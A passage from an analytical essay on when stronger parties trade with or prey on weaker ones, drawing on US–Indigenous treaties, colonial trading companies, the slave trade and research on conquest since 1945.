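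The timing of these credit arrangements supports the explanation. People were harder to hide than uncollected rubber, so credit would have done little to protect a village from slave traders. Travelers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade. They mentioned it often as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves.

Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travelers, who also described many raids. It is better evidence that trade could survive such a difference in strength than of how often it did. Trade also still involved force. When one chief couldn't repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats to clear the debt. If a single caravan had controlled access to a village, it could have offered terms only slightly better than no trade.

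Deals between a predator and its victim can also make predation more profitable. Privateers, who raided enemy merchant ships in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, made contracts with their victims to ransom what they captured. Leeson and Nowrasteh argue in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?* that this saved much of the wealth that plunder would otherwise have destroyed. Suppose a ship is worth 100 to its owner, but a privateer could get only 60 for it by taking it to port. Both do better if the owner pays a ransom of 80. But the privateer then earns 80 from a capture instead of 60, so it has more reason to look for another ship.

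### Leaving and forced labor

The weak can sometimes protect themselves by moving away. Leeson contrasts the African villages with medieval merchants, who could punish a ruler by taking their business elsewhere because he had to stay where he was. If a village had refused to trade with a caravan, the caravan could still have come back to rob it.

The ability to leave can matter a great deal even if nobody uses it. In the tax example, the gang takes 25 a year and leaves the villagers with 25. Suppose the villagers could move elsewhere and keep 36. This is their outside option, meaning what they can get without an agreement with the gang. To stop them from leaving, the gang has to cut the tax rate from 50 to 40 percent. The village then produces 60 a year, and the gang takes 24 and leaves the villagers with 36. The villagers gain 11 a year, while the gang loses only 1. If the outside option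 were 64, the gang would have to cut the rate to 20 percent and would collect 16.

A strong party may respond by making it harder to leave. In the first case, the gang would gain from guarding the roads only if this cost less than 1 a year. In the second, the gang could spend up to 9.

Being needed as a worker doesn't guarantee payment either, since a stronger party may be able to force people to work. The caravans that bought rubber on credit often used slaves to carry their goods. Suppose a paid worker produces 10 and earns 4, leaving the employer 6. A forced worker produces 7 and costs 2 to feed and guard, leaving 5, so paying is more profitable. If feeding and guarding cost only 0.5, forced labor would leave 6.5 and be more profitable than paying.

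Forced labor is easier to supervise when the task is simple, such as carrying a load along a road. Someone searching a forest for rubber, or running a dam as Brin's engineers did, has more chances to work badly without anyone noticing. A stronger party therefore has more reason to pay for skilled or scattered work, unless it can easily watch the workers or do the work itself.

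## What happened to exchange when one side became much stronger?

In 1789 the United States had fewer than 1,000 people in its armed forces, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, and it wanted land that Indigenous nations held and could defend. By 1890 it controlled almost all the land between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and the nations could no longer resist it. The two sides signed hundreds of treaties in between, leaving a long record of how they bargained as the United States grew stronger.

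### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) treated each land dispute as a series of choices. Settlers and the nation living on the land could each press a claim or drop it. If both pressed, they could negotiate or fight. As in Fearon's model, both sides would usually prefer a deal. Here the deal was a sale, at a price that depended on what each side expected to happen in a war.

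In an invented example, a tract of land is worth 40 to the nation living on it and 100 to the United States. A war over it would cost the nation 10. The table shows how the possible prices change as the United States grows stronger.

| U.S. chance of winning | Cost of war to the U.S. | Lowest price the nation would accept | Highest price the U.S. would pay | Prices that would make the sale an exchange |
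|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 18 | 90 | 40 to 90 |
| 70% | 20 | 2 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 0 | 10 | None |

In the first row, the United States can expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 from a war, so it would pay up to 90 for the land rather than fight. The nation can expect 0.7 × 40 − 10 = 18 from a war. Both sides prefer a sale to a war in every row. But in the last row the nation gets at most 10 for land worth 40 to it, so the sale can only be a coerced settlement.

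Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles by decade. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles became much more common and treaties ceased. The summary in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the more peaceful period at about 1830.

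The model doesn't readily explain the increase in fighting, because the outcome of a lopsided war should be easier to predict and the war therefore easier to avoid. The legal scholar Eric Kades describes several explanations that Anderson and McChesney suggested. One is that each side could misjudge the other's strength. Another is that some Native nations in the American West were hard to negotiate with because they had no leader who could hold warriors to an agreement.

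Their best-known answer is the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or with a local militia, bore much of the cost of a war. A professional army shifted that cost to taxpayers elsewhere. It also created a class of soldiers who gained from fighting, according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an Independent Institute essay that blames the federal government for most frontier violence.

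In the second row of the table, settlers who pay the full cost of a war expect a net gain of 50 from it, so they would pay up to 50 for the land. If taxpayers elsewhere cover nine tenths of the cost, the settlers expect 68 and would pay only 32. Suppose the nation overestimates its chances and would rather fight than accept less than 35. Settlers who pay the full cost of a war would still buy the land, but subsidized settlers would send for the army because 35 is more than they would pay.

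### How much did the army matter?

The timing doesn't fit the argument very well. The armed forces had more than 10,000 members by 1809 and more than 45,000 by 1814, during the war with Britain, but treaties outnumbered battles for decades afterwards. The army also shrank for about ten years after 1867, when fighting was frequent.

The early US government sometimes used soldiers to protect Indigenous land. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Indigenous nations, though more settlers kept coming. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that it would always be better to send troops against such intruders than to fight an expensive war for their benefit. An 1807 law allowed the army to remove intruders.

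Settlers later gained enough influence in Congress to change this policy. Laws passed from 1830 to 1841 gave people who had occupied public land illegally the first right to buy it. Whether an army makes predation easier may therefore depend on who can direct it as well as on its size.

People outside the regular army could be just as violent. In 1864 Colonel John Chivington attacked a peaceful Cheyenne camp that was under army protection at Sand Creek, Colorado. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) notes that Chivington's men were local volunteers serving for 100 days, and that an army court of inquiry condemned the massacre. This is a single case, but it contradicts the idea that part-time soldiers reliably prefer peace.

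Battle counts depend on which fights are included. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* reports more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the army, while Charles Paulin's 1932 atlas lists 160 major battles. Civilian volunteers and state units also fought many others. A list based on army records would leave out many of these, and could make violence seem to rise only because the army was doing more of the fighting.

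Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, but negotiation continued. A reference book from ABC-CLIO counts 374 ratified treaties, followed by another 97 agreements between 1870 and 1904. The drop to zero treaties therefore exaggerates the change.

A publicly funded army may well have made settlers more willing to fight, as Anderson and McChesney argue. But the army grew along with the settler population, the railroads and the settlers' political influence, so comparing decades can't show how much the army contributed.

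### When did the terms get worse?

The terms of the treaties worsened before battles began to outnumber treaties. The political scientist Arthur Spirling scored the wording of almost 600 treaty documents from conciliatory to harsh and found that it became harsher over the nineteenth century. The title of Spirling (2014), *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, places the decisive gap in power in the 1820s, when treaties were still far more common than battles. Wording is an imperfect measure, since the United States could still fail to make the payments promised in a politely written treaty.

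The arrival of settlers also made nations lose land sooner. Between 1790 and 1871, a county's land was more likely to pass to the United States in a given decade if neighboring counties had more settlers when the decade began. This remained true after accounting for settlers in the county itself, and even a sparse settler population nearby made a difference. In an ordinary market, by contrast, landowners could charge more or wait for a better offer when more people wanted their land.

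Federal law prevented much of the competition for Indigenous nations' land. Only the government could buy it, though the nations could refuse its offers. Britain had adopted this rule in 1763, Congress continued it in 1790, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that the rule kept prices low by stopping settlers and land companies from bidding against one another.

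*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), a thesis that tested how force affected the terms of treaties, found that military strength lowered prices too. Terry Anderson chaired Wood's thesis committee, so this isn't an independent check on Anderson and McChesney's approach. Still, the finding that force affected the terms of trade makes it harder to treat raiding and trading as opposites.

The prices of a few large land sales don't settle the question. A list by Crawford, the commissioner of Indian affairs, shows that the Wyandots, Delawares and others ceded 11.8 million acres in 1795 for $210,000, or about 1.8 cents an acre. In 1803 the Delawares, Shawnees and others received $4,000 for about two million acres, or 0.2 cents an acre. In 1851 the Dakota sold most of their land for about 12 cents an acre, according to Why Treaties Matter's *1851 Dakota Land Cession Treaties*.

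The 1851 price is higher even relative to the government's minimum price for settlers, which was $1 an acre at the first auctions and $1.25 from 1820. But these tracts differed in quality and location, so testing Wood's claim would require comparing similar land. The Dakota also received little of the 1851 price, which the government had promised to pay over several decades.

The Senate also struck the article that let the Dakota keep a strip of land along the Minnesota River, though later legislation restored it. In California, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties in 1851, ceding about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator Weller of California explained that some of the reservations contained minerals and that the whole army could not have kept miners out.

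Weller was describing a commitment problem. Even officials who meant to keep a promise could not guarantee that settlers would respect it or that Congress would enforce it. By 1900 the United States had acted as many as five times to acquire land in some present-day counties. As in Fearon's model of repeated concessions, giving up one piece of land didn't protect the rest.

The total price is hard to establish because many payments took decades. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) maps 222 cessions covering 576 million acres within the Louisiana Purchase alone. The United States had paid France $15 million for that territory, but this bought only the right to acquire the land from the people who lived there. A few payments to them continue today. The largest, according to Lee's *Accounting for Conquest* (2017), is $30,000 a year for 10 million acres that the Pawnee ceded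 in 1857, or three tenths of a cent per acre each year.

### Were the early treaties exchange?

After the Revolution, the United States first demanded huge areas of Ohio from Native nations as compensation for their alliance with Britain, rather than offering fair prices (Windisch, 2018). The nations resisted together, and the government found it could not enforce its claim.

American leaders said openly that they paid for Native land because buying it would cost less than driving people from it. George Washington gave Congress this advice in 1783, and the writer Pelatiah Webster agreed in 1791 that it was "much cheaper to purchase their lands, than to dispossess them by force". Both were responding to recent experience. In the 1763 uprising led by Pontiac, the nations around the Great Lakes had killed about 2,000 colonists and captured most of the forts in the region.

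The big sale of 1795 came after a war. Northern nations had crushed American expeditions in 1790 and 1791, but General Anthony Wayne defeated them in 1794, and they ceded the 11.8 million acres the following year. The United States paid them, and the treaty may have spared both sides further losses, but the nations probably would not have sold the land if the United States had left them alone.

Kades argues that American officials had more options than raiding or trading. They preferred ordinary bargaining because it was cheap, and when it failed they turned to bluffs, threats and secret payments to chiefs. Kades believes they would have been more brutal, or more humane, if that had been cheaper.

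A simple game from Kades shows why a stronger side would use such tactics. A peaceful deal creates 10 units of benefit to divide. If both sides bargain hard, they go to war, and the United States gets 2 while the nation gets nothing. If only the United States bargains hard, it gets 9 and the nation gets 1. If only the nation does, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. Each side does better by giving way if it believes the other will not, so even a side that would certainly win a war can gain by making its threats more convincing.

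Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, add violence before the bargaining. In their model, settlers first choose how much to harass a nation, which then chooses how much to resist. The settlers then make an offer, and a refusal leads to war. Settlers gain from harassment if it lowers the price by more than it costs them. They use less of it when violence costs them more or resistance costs the nation less. The land can be sold without a war even though violence lowered the price.

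Disease and the loss of wild game had a similar effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Smallpox reduced the Mohawk from about 8,100 people to 2,000 in the 1630s, and later settlements drove away the animals that many nations depended on. Suppose these losses lower the land's value to its inhabitants from 40 to 10. If they then sell it for 12, the sale looks like an exchange because they gain 2 over keeping the damaged land. But they are still 28 worse off than before the settlers came, and by that comparison the sale looks like predation.

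Some Indigenous nations nevertheless bargained well. In *Dispossession and Integration*, Nichols (2017) argues that many southeastern leaders kept real influence over negotiations between 1801 and 1834, and that the Chickasaws in particular made shrewd deals with the United States. In Michigan, where settlers wanted the land less, most Indigenous people refused to move west. Some used their treaty payments to buy land at public sales.

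The early treaties were therefore a mixture of exchange and coerced settlement. The sales most likely to have been exchanges were those by nations that could have refused and kept their land. Such sales probably became rarer after the War of 1812, when the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes a buyer's market in which many nations had little choice but to sell. Battles did not outnumber treaties until decades later, so counts of battles and treaties mostly miss the change from exchange to coerced settlement.

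### Trading companies and local rulers

European trading companies in Asia are a second comparison. Phillips and Sharman (2020) call the largest ones company-states in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*. Private investors owned them and expected a profit, but they could also wage war, sign treaties and collect taxes.

The English East India Company was weak when it first came to India. The Mughal emperor ruled over 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry. Before 1750 the company rarely had more than 1,000 troops, and local rulers generally refused to let it build forts, according to the London Review of Books' *Outsourcing Empire*. The company made deals that benefited both sides and accepted the emperor's formal authority.

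The Mughal Empire declined during the eighteenth century, and the East India Company came to rely much more on its own armies. It eventually ruled a territory and population far larger than Britain's. The company had always pursued profit, so its early restraint was probably a response to Mughal strength. But the growing rivalry between European powers also gave it new reasons to arm, and the Mughal collapse removed a government it could make reliable agreements with.

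The Dutch East India Company used force much earlier. One of its first governors-general insisted that the company could not sustain trade without war, or war without trade. Phillips and Sharman note that company-states used violence extensively wherever they could get away with it, sometimes with genocidal effects, but made concessions to more powerful rulers. This variation is useful evidence because it occurred at a single time, so a general change in European attitudes can't explain it.

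The Hudson's Bay Company in North America is the best example of lasting trade. Its 1670 charter allowed it to make war on Indigenous peoples, but it depended almost entirely on them for furs and succeeded more through diplomacy than war. It kept its powers of government until 1870. Kades similarly suggests that France had relatively peaceful relations with Indigenous nations because French traders needed skilled trappers, while British settlers wanted to clear the land for farming.

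The Hudson's Bay Company had more to lose than the United States did by driving its partners away, because it needed its trappers much as Aldra needed Brin's engineers to run the dam.

### Exchange at the expense of others

Trade between two parties can also reward one of them for preying on a third. In the Atlantic slave trade, Europeans usually bought captives from African rulers and merchants instead of seizing people themselves. For the buyers and sellers, this was an exchange from which both gained, but the captives had no say in it.

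Suppose a ruler has to spend 10 to capture someone from a neighboring community. The captive is worth 5 to the ruler but 20 to a trader on the coast. Without the trader, the ruler would lose 5 on the raid. If the trader pays 15, the ruler and the trader each gain 5. Peaceful trade on the coast can therefore cause violence against communities inland.

Payment in guns could make this worse. Guns made further raids easier, and neighbors who feared those raids needed their own guns, which they could get by selling captives. The economic historian Warren Whatley found evidence of such a cycle in the eighteenth-century British slave trade. Extra gunpowder imports led to more slave exports, which in turn led to more gunpowder imports.

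The damage may have lasted for centuries. In a 2008 study of Africa's slave trades, the economist Nathan Nunn found that the countries that lost the most people tend to be poorer today. This is a correlation across countries, but Nunn also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves to argue that the slave trades caused much of the difference.

### How much can a few cases show?

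These histories are better evidence of how exchange can change than of how often it does. The United States and the East India Company both grew more willing to use force as it became easier for them, and the Dutch company treated strong and weak neighbors differently. Each comparison involves the same stronger party, so some of its features stay constant, which makes power a more plausible explanation for the differences in its behavior.

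The 374 ratified treaties are much closer to one long case than to 374 separate tests. They all had the same buyer, many nations signed more than one, and a change in federal policy could affect dozens of them at once.

The cases are also famous partly because they ended in conquest or enslavement. A strong state that traded quietly with a weak neighbor for two centuries would attract less attention. Even if three relationships picked at random had all ended in predation, the true rate could be well below 100 percent. At a true rate of 37 percent, all three would end that way about one time in 20. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of relationships in which one side became much stronger, chosen without looking at how they ended.

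## How often does conquest succeed, and does it pay?

Most lists of states leave out the Indigenous nations that lost their land to the United States, so the usual figures on conquest leave them out too. Even the listed states were in real danger of disappearing before 1945.

### Whole states

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

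If that world had 65 states, one death every three years means each state faced a risk of about 0.5 percent a year. A state facing this risk for 130 years would have a 51 percent chance of surviving. This fits Fazal's *State Death*, which opens with the fact that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. At the same rate, today's world would lose about one state a year.

Very few states have been annexed out of existence since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within seven months. Strong states have continued to coerce their neighbors, though, by overthrowing their governments. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978, but neither took much land. Fazal also counts some occupations after the American invasions of Afghanistan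 and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States didn't want to keep the territory.

States that lay between two rivals were especially likely to lose their independence. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia.

Such a buffer state can disappear even if neither rival wants to conquer it. Suppose that conquering it would be a net loss of 2 for either rival, but letting the other take it would be a loss of 10, because that would put an enemy army on the border. A government that sees more than a 20 percent chance of its rival invading does better to invade first. Both rivals would prefer to leave the buffer state alone, but neither can guarantee that it will. The buffer state can do little about this commitment problem, however much it offers them.

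Commercial treaties gave weak states little protection. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, imperial powers kept embassies and consulates in Latin American and Middle Eastern countries, which survived more often than African and Asian countries that had only trade deals with those powers. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later took over all three. The missions may not explain the difference in survival, since an empire had little reason to open one in a country it expected to conquer.

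About half of the states that lost their independence through violence after 1816 later regained it. Nationalist resistance was an important predictor of recovery, and Fazal notes that invaders find such resistance hard to foresee.

### Whose deaths count?

The drop after 1945 depends partly on what counts as a state. In *How States Die*, Lemke also counts "territorial contenders", which control territory without foreign recognition. Gleditsch, in a review of the book, gives Somaliland as an example.

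Lemke's chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) finds that, in the developing world, death became less likely after 1945 only for these contenders. Lemke concludes that the earlier finding of a drop among recognized states depends on including the developed world. This counts against the idea that an international norm saved weak states, because such a norm should protect recognized states first.

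The result may partly reflect a shortage of cases. If a list includes few recognized states in Africa and Asia before 1945, a real fall in their death rate would be hard to detect. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths have counted non-Western states more fully, and Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* reports that the number of these states falls from 1816–20 onward. Dagestan, for example, lasted from 1834 to 1859, and Herat from 1829 to 1863. Including such states would make the period before 1945 look more dangerous and the later drop larger.

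### Pieces of states

Most attempts at conquest since 1945 have aimed to take only part of a state. Before then, most wars over territory led to land changing hands. We calculated the rates below from political scientist Mark Zacher's counts of territorial wars, which Goettlich (2025) reproduces in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*.

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Share that redistributed territory | Redistributions per decade |
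|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 79% | 2.3 |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 89% | 5.7 |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 30% | 2.2 |

The share fell sharply after 1945. Territory was redistributed about as many times per decade as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but several times as many states could have lost land. The share is only a rough guide to how often conquest succeeds, because an attacker can also lose territory in a war it started.

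The table also leaves out land that states took without a war. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, calls it a fait accompli when a state seizes land and bets that the other side won't attack to get it back. States rarely gain land by demanding it. In a 2017 article, Altman counted 112 land grabs from 1918 to 2016 and only 13 cases in which a state gave up territory under a public threat.

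States can often seize islands without starting a war. Of the 36 island seizures between 1918 and 2018, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases.

Victims give way when they would lose more by fighting than they could expect to regain. Suppose a neighbor seizes an island worth 2 to its owner, who has an 80 percent chance of retaking it but would suffer losses of 5 in the attempt. Fighting would be worth 0.8 × 2 − 5 = −3.4, so the owner does better to protest and accept the loss. If the neighbor had seized a province worth 50, and retaking it meant losses of 20 with the same chance of success, fighting would be worth 0.8 × 50 − 20 = 20. A state that wants land without a war should therefore take a little at a time.

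Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that since 1945 states have increasingly seized small territories instead of starting wars to occupy large ones. They have also increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, which makes a military response less likely.

A garrison matters because an attacker has to fire on troops to take the land. Altman therefore often recommends a "tripwire", a small force stationed where a rival might try to seize land, although sending one can provoke the rival. The Falklands had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. Argentina's leaders wrongly expected Britain to accept the loss of the islands, and about 900 people died in the war that followed.

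Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024, or about 16 a decade. According to the Dickey Center, the book shows that many of the wars since 1945 began with miscalculated faits accomplis, in which a state seized territory hoping to avoid war.

### Why take a nearly worthless place?

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, studied attempts at conquest since 1945 and found that neither the material value of the land nor the ethnicity of its inhabitants explained most of them. They argue that actors more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Military officers may gain promotion or political office from a successful seizure, especially in countries where the army has a lot of political power.

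This resembles the political bias in Jackson and Morelli's model. An officer who becomes a national hero gets a large share of the gains from a seizure, while the rest of the country bears most of the risk. So conquest can continue even if the conquering state doesn't benefit from it.

Domestic politics can also make valuable land less attractive. *Resources and Territorial Claims* examined South America from 1830 to 2001 and found that states were less likely to claim territory with oil or minerals than territory without them. The benefits of these resources tend to go to particular groups, so other groups at home may oppose acquiring the land. The data cover claims rather than seizures, but they show the opposite of what we would expect if states simply sought profit.

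### Restraint among empires

European states conquered much of Africa and Asia between 1815 and 1914, but Goettlich points out that they never took territory from one another's established colonies during that period.

In data from the political scientist Kalevi Holsti, colonial rivalry caused four of the 29 wars between Europeans from 1715 to 1814, but none of the 18 from 1815 to 1914. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of finding none among 18 wars would have been about 7 percent, so the change was probably not luck, though we can't rule out luck from these numbers alone. The count also depends on the definition used, which leaves out the Philippines, taken from Spain by the United States in 1898.

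Goettlich attributes the restraint mainly to law and shared ideas. European governments drew precise colonial boundaries and treated them as binding. They saw one another as "civilized" nations with rights that they denied to the people they colonized. Many also thought war would harm the trade that colonies were meant to promote. Nationalists often demanded land in Europe because people of their nation lived there, but this argument seldom applied to colonies.

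The great powers may have had other reasons not to fight over colonies. A war over a colony could have spread to Europe, where they could do each other enormous damage. For most of the century, an empire could also expand more easily by attacking a poorly armed African kingdom than by attacking a French or British colony. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, France withdrew rather than fight a stronger Britain, which was closer to a coerced settlement than to respect for an agreed boundary.

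Whatever the reason, the strong restrained themselves only toward one another. Goettlich calls their rules an "etiquette of thieves".

### Why did large conquests become rare?

Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the UN Charter adopted in 1945 and the United States supported. Members of the League of Nations had promised something similar in 1919, but 16 of the 18 territorial conflicts between 1918 and 1945 still redistributed land, so a written rule was evidently not enough to prevent conquest.

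Altman doubts that the norm against conquest explains much of the decline in large seizures. If it did, small seizures should have declined too, but seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places did not. Altman concludes that states were avoiding war rather than conquest. This pattern is good evidence against a norm that restrains all seizures equally, but governments might still obey the norm for large conquests and ignore it for small ones.

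*The Vanishing Peace*, a dissertation covering all neighboring states from 1816 to 2001, has evidence that the norm matters. As the norm grew stronger, neighbors with settled borders became far less likely to go to war than similar neighbors with disputed borders. We would expect this if the norm protected agreed borders, because an invader could no longer hope to keep what it took.

The same dissertation argues that the norm made wars harder to end formally. Fewer than a third of wars between states since the Second World War have ended in a peace treaty. A government that signs away land can no longer expect to retake it later, so it prefers a ceasefire that leaves its claim open. In Fearon's model, binding promises help two sides reach a deal, but on the dissertation's account they make the losing side less willing to sign one.

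*The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) also argues that a rule about territory is too narrow an explanation, because declarations of war and peace treaties have become rarer along with conquests. It proposes that states came to see war itself as illegitimate. This would explain why they prefer faits accomplis, which they can present as something less than war.

Nuclear weapons may have deterred great powers from invading one another, but they did not prevent small seizures of territory. Altman (2018) found that nuclear powers had fought each other twice, over a river island on the Chinese–Soviet border in 1969 and over mountain positions at Kargil in 1999. Nuclear weapons also can't explain why most of Latin America's territorial disputes had ended by the 1930s. Schultz (2025) notes in *Holding the World Together?* that no settled border in the region came back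 into dispute during the Second World War.

American power helped reverse Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, but the United States tolerated Israel's seizures of land in 1967 and Turkey's in Cyprus in 1974. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli advocacy think tank, summarizes a study that found that the UN condemned fewer than a third of conquests after the Second World War. The center has a stake in this question, but Altman's island cases also suggest that a conqueror often has little to fear from third parties.

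The last explanation is that conquest became less profitable. This may have contributed, but it fits the evidence less well than the growing damage done by war. Fazal notes that growing trade let countries get one another's resources without force. But if land had lost its value, states should have stopped seizing nearly worthless islands first. Instead they kept taking those and mostly stopped taking large, productive territories, which they could seldom seize without a major war.

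Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because the UN Charter, nuclear weapons and American dominance all arrived at about the same time. Many governments also don't want any other country's territory. Schultz estimates that 80 percent of pairs of neighboring countries in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had resolved their last one at least 20 years earlier. Only 24 pairs, or 7 percent, had an active dispute that had involved military threats or force in the previous 20 years.

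### What a conqueror can collect

A conquest pays if the conqueror gains more than it loses through the war, the occupation and any punishment by other states. Many writers have argued that modern economies are too complex to exploit by force. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman tested this claim on occupied industrial societies, including Nazi-occupied Western Europe, Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe and Japan's empire.

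Liberman found that a ruthless conqueror could make an occupied industrial country pay. Economic historians estimate that France gave Germany roughly a third of its output or more in each full year of occupation. Modern conditions made this easier in some ways. Factories can't move, and an occupier can take over the existing tax offices and police. City workers need wages and food rations, so they have less freedom to refuse than a farmer who grows enough to eat.

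Occupiers gained less when they used less repression or stayed for a long time. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect German coal, workers went on strike and production collapsed for months. The Soviet Union took a great deal from Eastern Europe after 1945, especially from East Germany, but it gained less in later decades and may eventually have subsidized the region.

Liberman mainly compares what an occupier collected with what it spent on controlling the population. This comparison doesn't show that starting the war was worthwhile. Germany's occupation of France was profitable while it lasted, but the wider war destroyed the German state.

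Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that the spread of multinational production has made advanced economies less rewarding to conquer. If a factory spends 70% of its revenue on parts and designs from abroad, a conqueror could gain at most the remaining 30%, and would gain nothing if the foreign suppliers stopped delivering. Skilled workers can also leave, or work without much effort or imagination.

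Liberman and Brooks can both be right, because their evidence comes from different economies. In 1941, a coal mine or steel mill could run under guard, with most of what it needed nearby, but a modern chip factory depends on specialized machines and experts in several countries. Brooks doesn't extend his argument to poor countries that mainly export raw materials, where a conqueror can still take most of what is valuable.

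### What colonies cost and yielded

How profitable colonialism was depends on the colony and on whose gains and losses are counted. In Java, the Dutch government required peasants to grow coffee, sugar and other crops for export. The economic historians Jan Luiten van Zanden and Arthur van Riel estimate that the surplus sent to the Netherlands in the 1850s equaled about half of all domestic Dutch tax revenue. Forced cultivation was very profitable for the Dutch state, but it greatly harmed the Javanese, some of whom suffered famine in the 1840s.

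Britain's empire looks less profitable for the country as a whole. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback studied company accounts and public spending from 1860 to 1912. Investments in the empire at first earned more than those at home, but the advantage disappeared in the 1880s. British taxpayers paid for most of the empire's defense. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire mainly transferred money from middle-class taxpayers to wealthier investors.

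An empire can survive even if it loses money for the country as a whole. In an invented example, a colony costs taxpayers 10 a year to defend and earns investors 6, so the country loses 4. But if the investors pay only 1 of the 10 in taxes, they gain 5 and have a reason to lobby for keeping the colony.

Conquest could also be cheap when the conquered paid for their own administration. The economist Elise Huillery calculated in 2014 that French West Africa took only 0.29 percent of the French state's annual spending, most of it for the military and central administration. French taxpayers provided about 2 percent of the colony's public revenue, and Africans provided nearly all the rest. Even a small profit for French companies or settlers could make the colony seem worthwhile to the government in Paris. None of these accounts includes what the colonized people lost, so even an unprofitable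 colony could be a case of predation.

### Conquest since 2020

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was unusual because it aimed at a whole country, as RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) notes. Russia failed to take Kyiv. That September, it declared the annexation of four more regions, parts of which it didn't control, and by late 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine fit Altman's findings. Russia took Crimea, a limited territory, quickly and almost without bloodshed in 2014, but its attempt to take far more in 2022 led to a long and extremely deadly war. The land is unlikely to repay what the war has cost Russia, but its leaders may value control of Ukraine for reasons that have little to do with money.

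Other recent conflicts over territory have been smaller. In *Shifting Grounds*, Öztürk lists the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, Israel's 2023 incursion into Gaza and the 2025 border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia. In 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day, and almost all of the region's Armenians fled. Most governments already regarded the region as part of Azerbaijan, so a count of land taken from other states could leave out this conquest, one of the most complete in recent years.

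President Trump has threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal, but said in January 2026 that the United States would not use force to get Greenland. Threats like these can bring concessions without appearing in any list of conquests.

Ukraine and most Western governments have refused to recognize Russia's annexations, even where they expect Russia to stay in control. Their refusal makes the conquest less valuable, because foreign companies that invest there risk sanctions and may not be able to defend their property rights in courts abroad.

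## Does trade keep the peace, even between unequal partners?

Sanctions on annexed land reduce what a conqueror gains after a war. An older hope is that the prospect of losing trade will stop governments from starting one. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that two nations that trade come to depend on each other. After the Second World War, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, partly for this reason. France and Germany have not fought since, but NATO, nuclear weapons and West German democracy arrived at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much trade contributed.

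### What trade adds to the cost of war

In the bargaining model, trade that a war would interrupt adds to the cost of fighting, so it widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Even a little trade can matter. In the earlier example with private information, A did slightly better on average by demanding the whole prize, with an even chance of war, than by safely demanding 0.92. If a war would also cost A trade worth 0.02, the safe demand is worth 0.94 to A, counting the trade, and the risky one is worth 0.935 on average. A therefore makes the safe demand, and the risk of war falls from 50 percent to zero.

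Trade may also help governments learn how determined a rival is. Stopping trade hurts the side that does it, so a government can show its resolve this way without fighting. The economists Liu and Yang find that countries negotiate more when their threats to disrupt trade become more credible.

It isn't obvious that lost trade matters much compared with the other losses from war. *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (Thoenig 2024) reviews the estimates. The economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor found that wars between 1870 and 1997 cut trade between opponents by 85 percent and their trade with neutral countries by 12 percent, and that recovery took about ten years. They calculated that lost trade made the Second World War about a third more expensive for the countries that fought in it. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig 2008) found a drop of only about 38 percent between opponents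 and no clear effect on trade with neutral countries, but its data begin in 1950 and include minor clashes.

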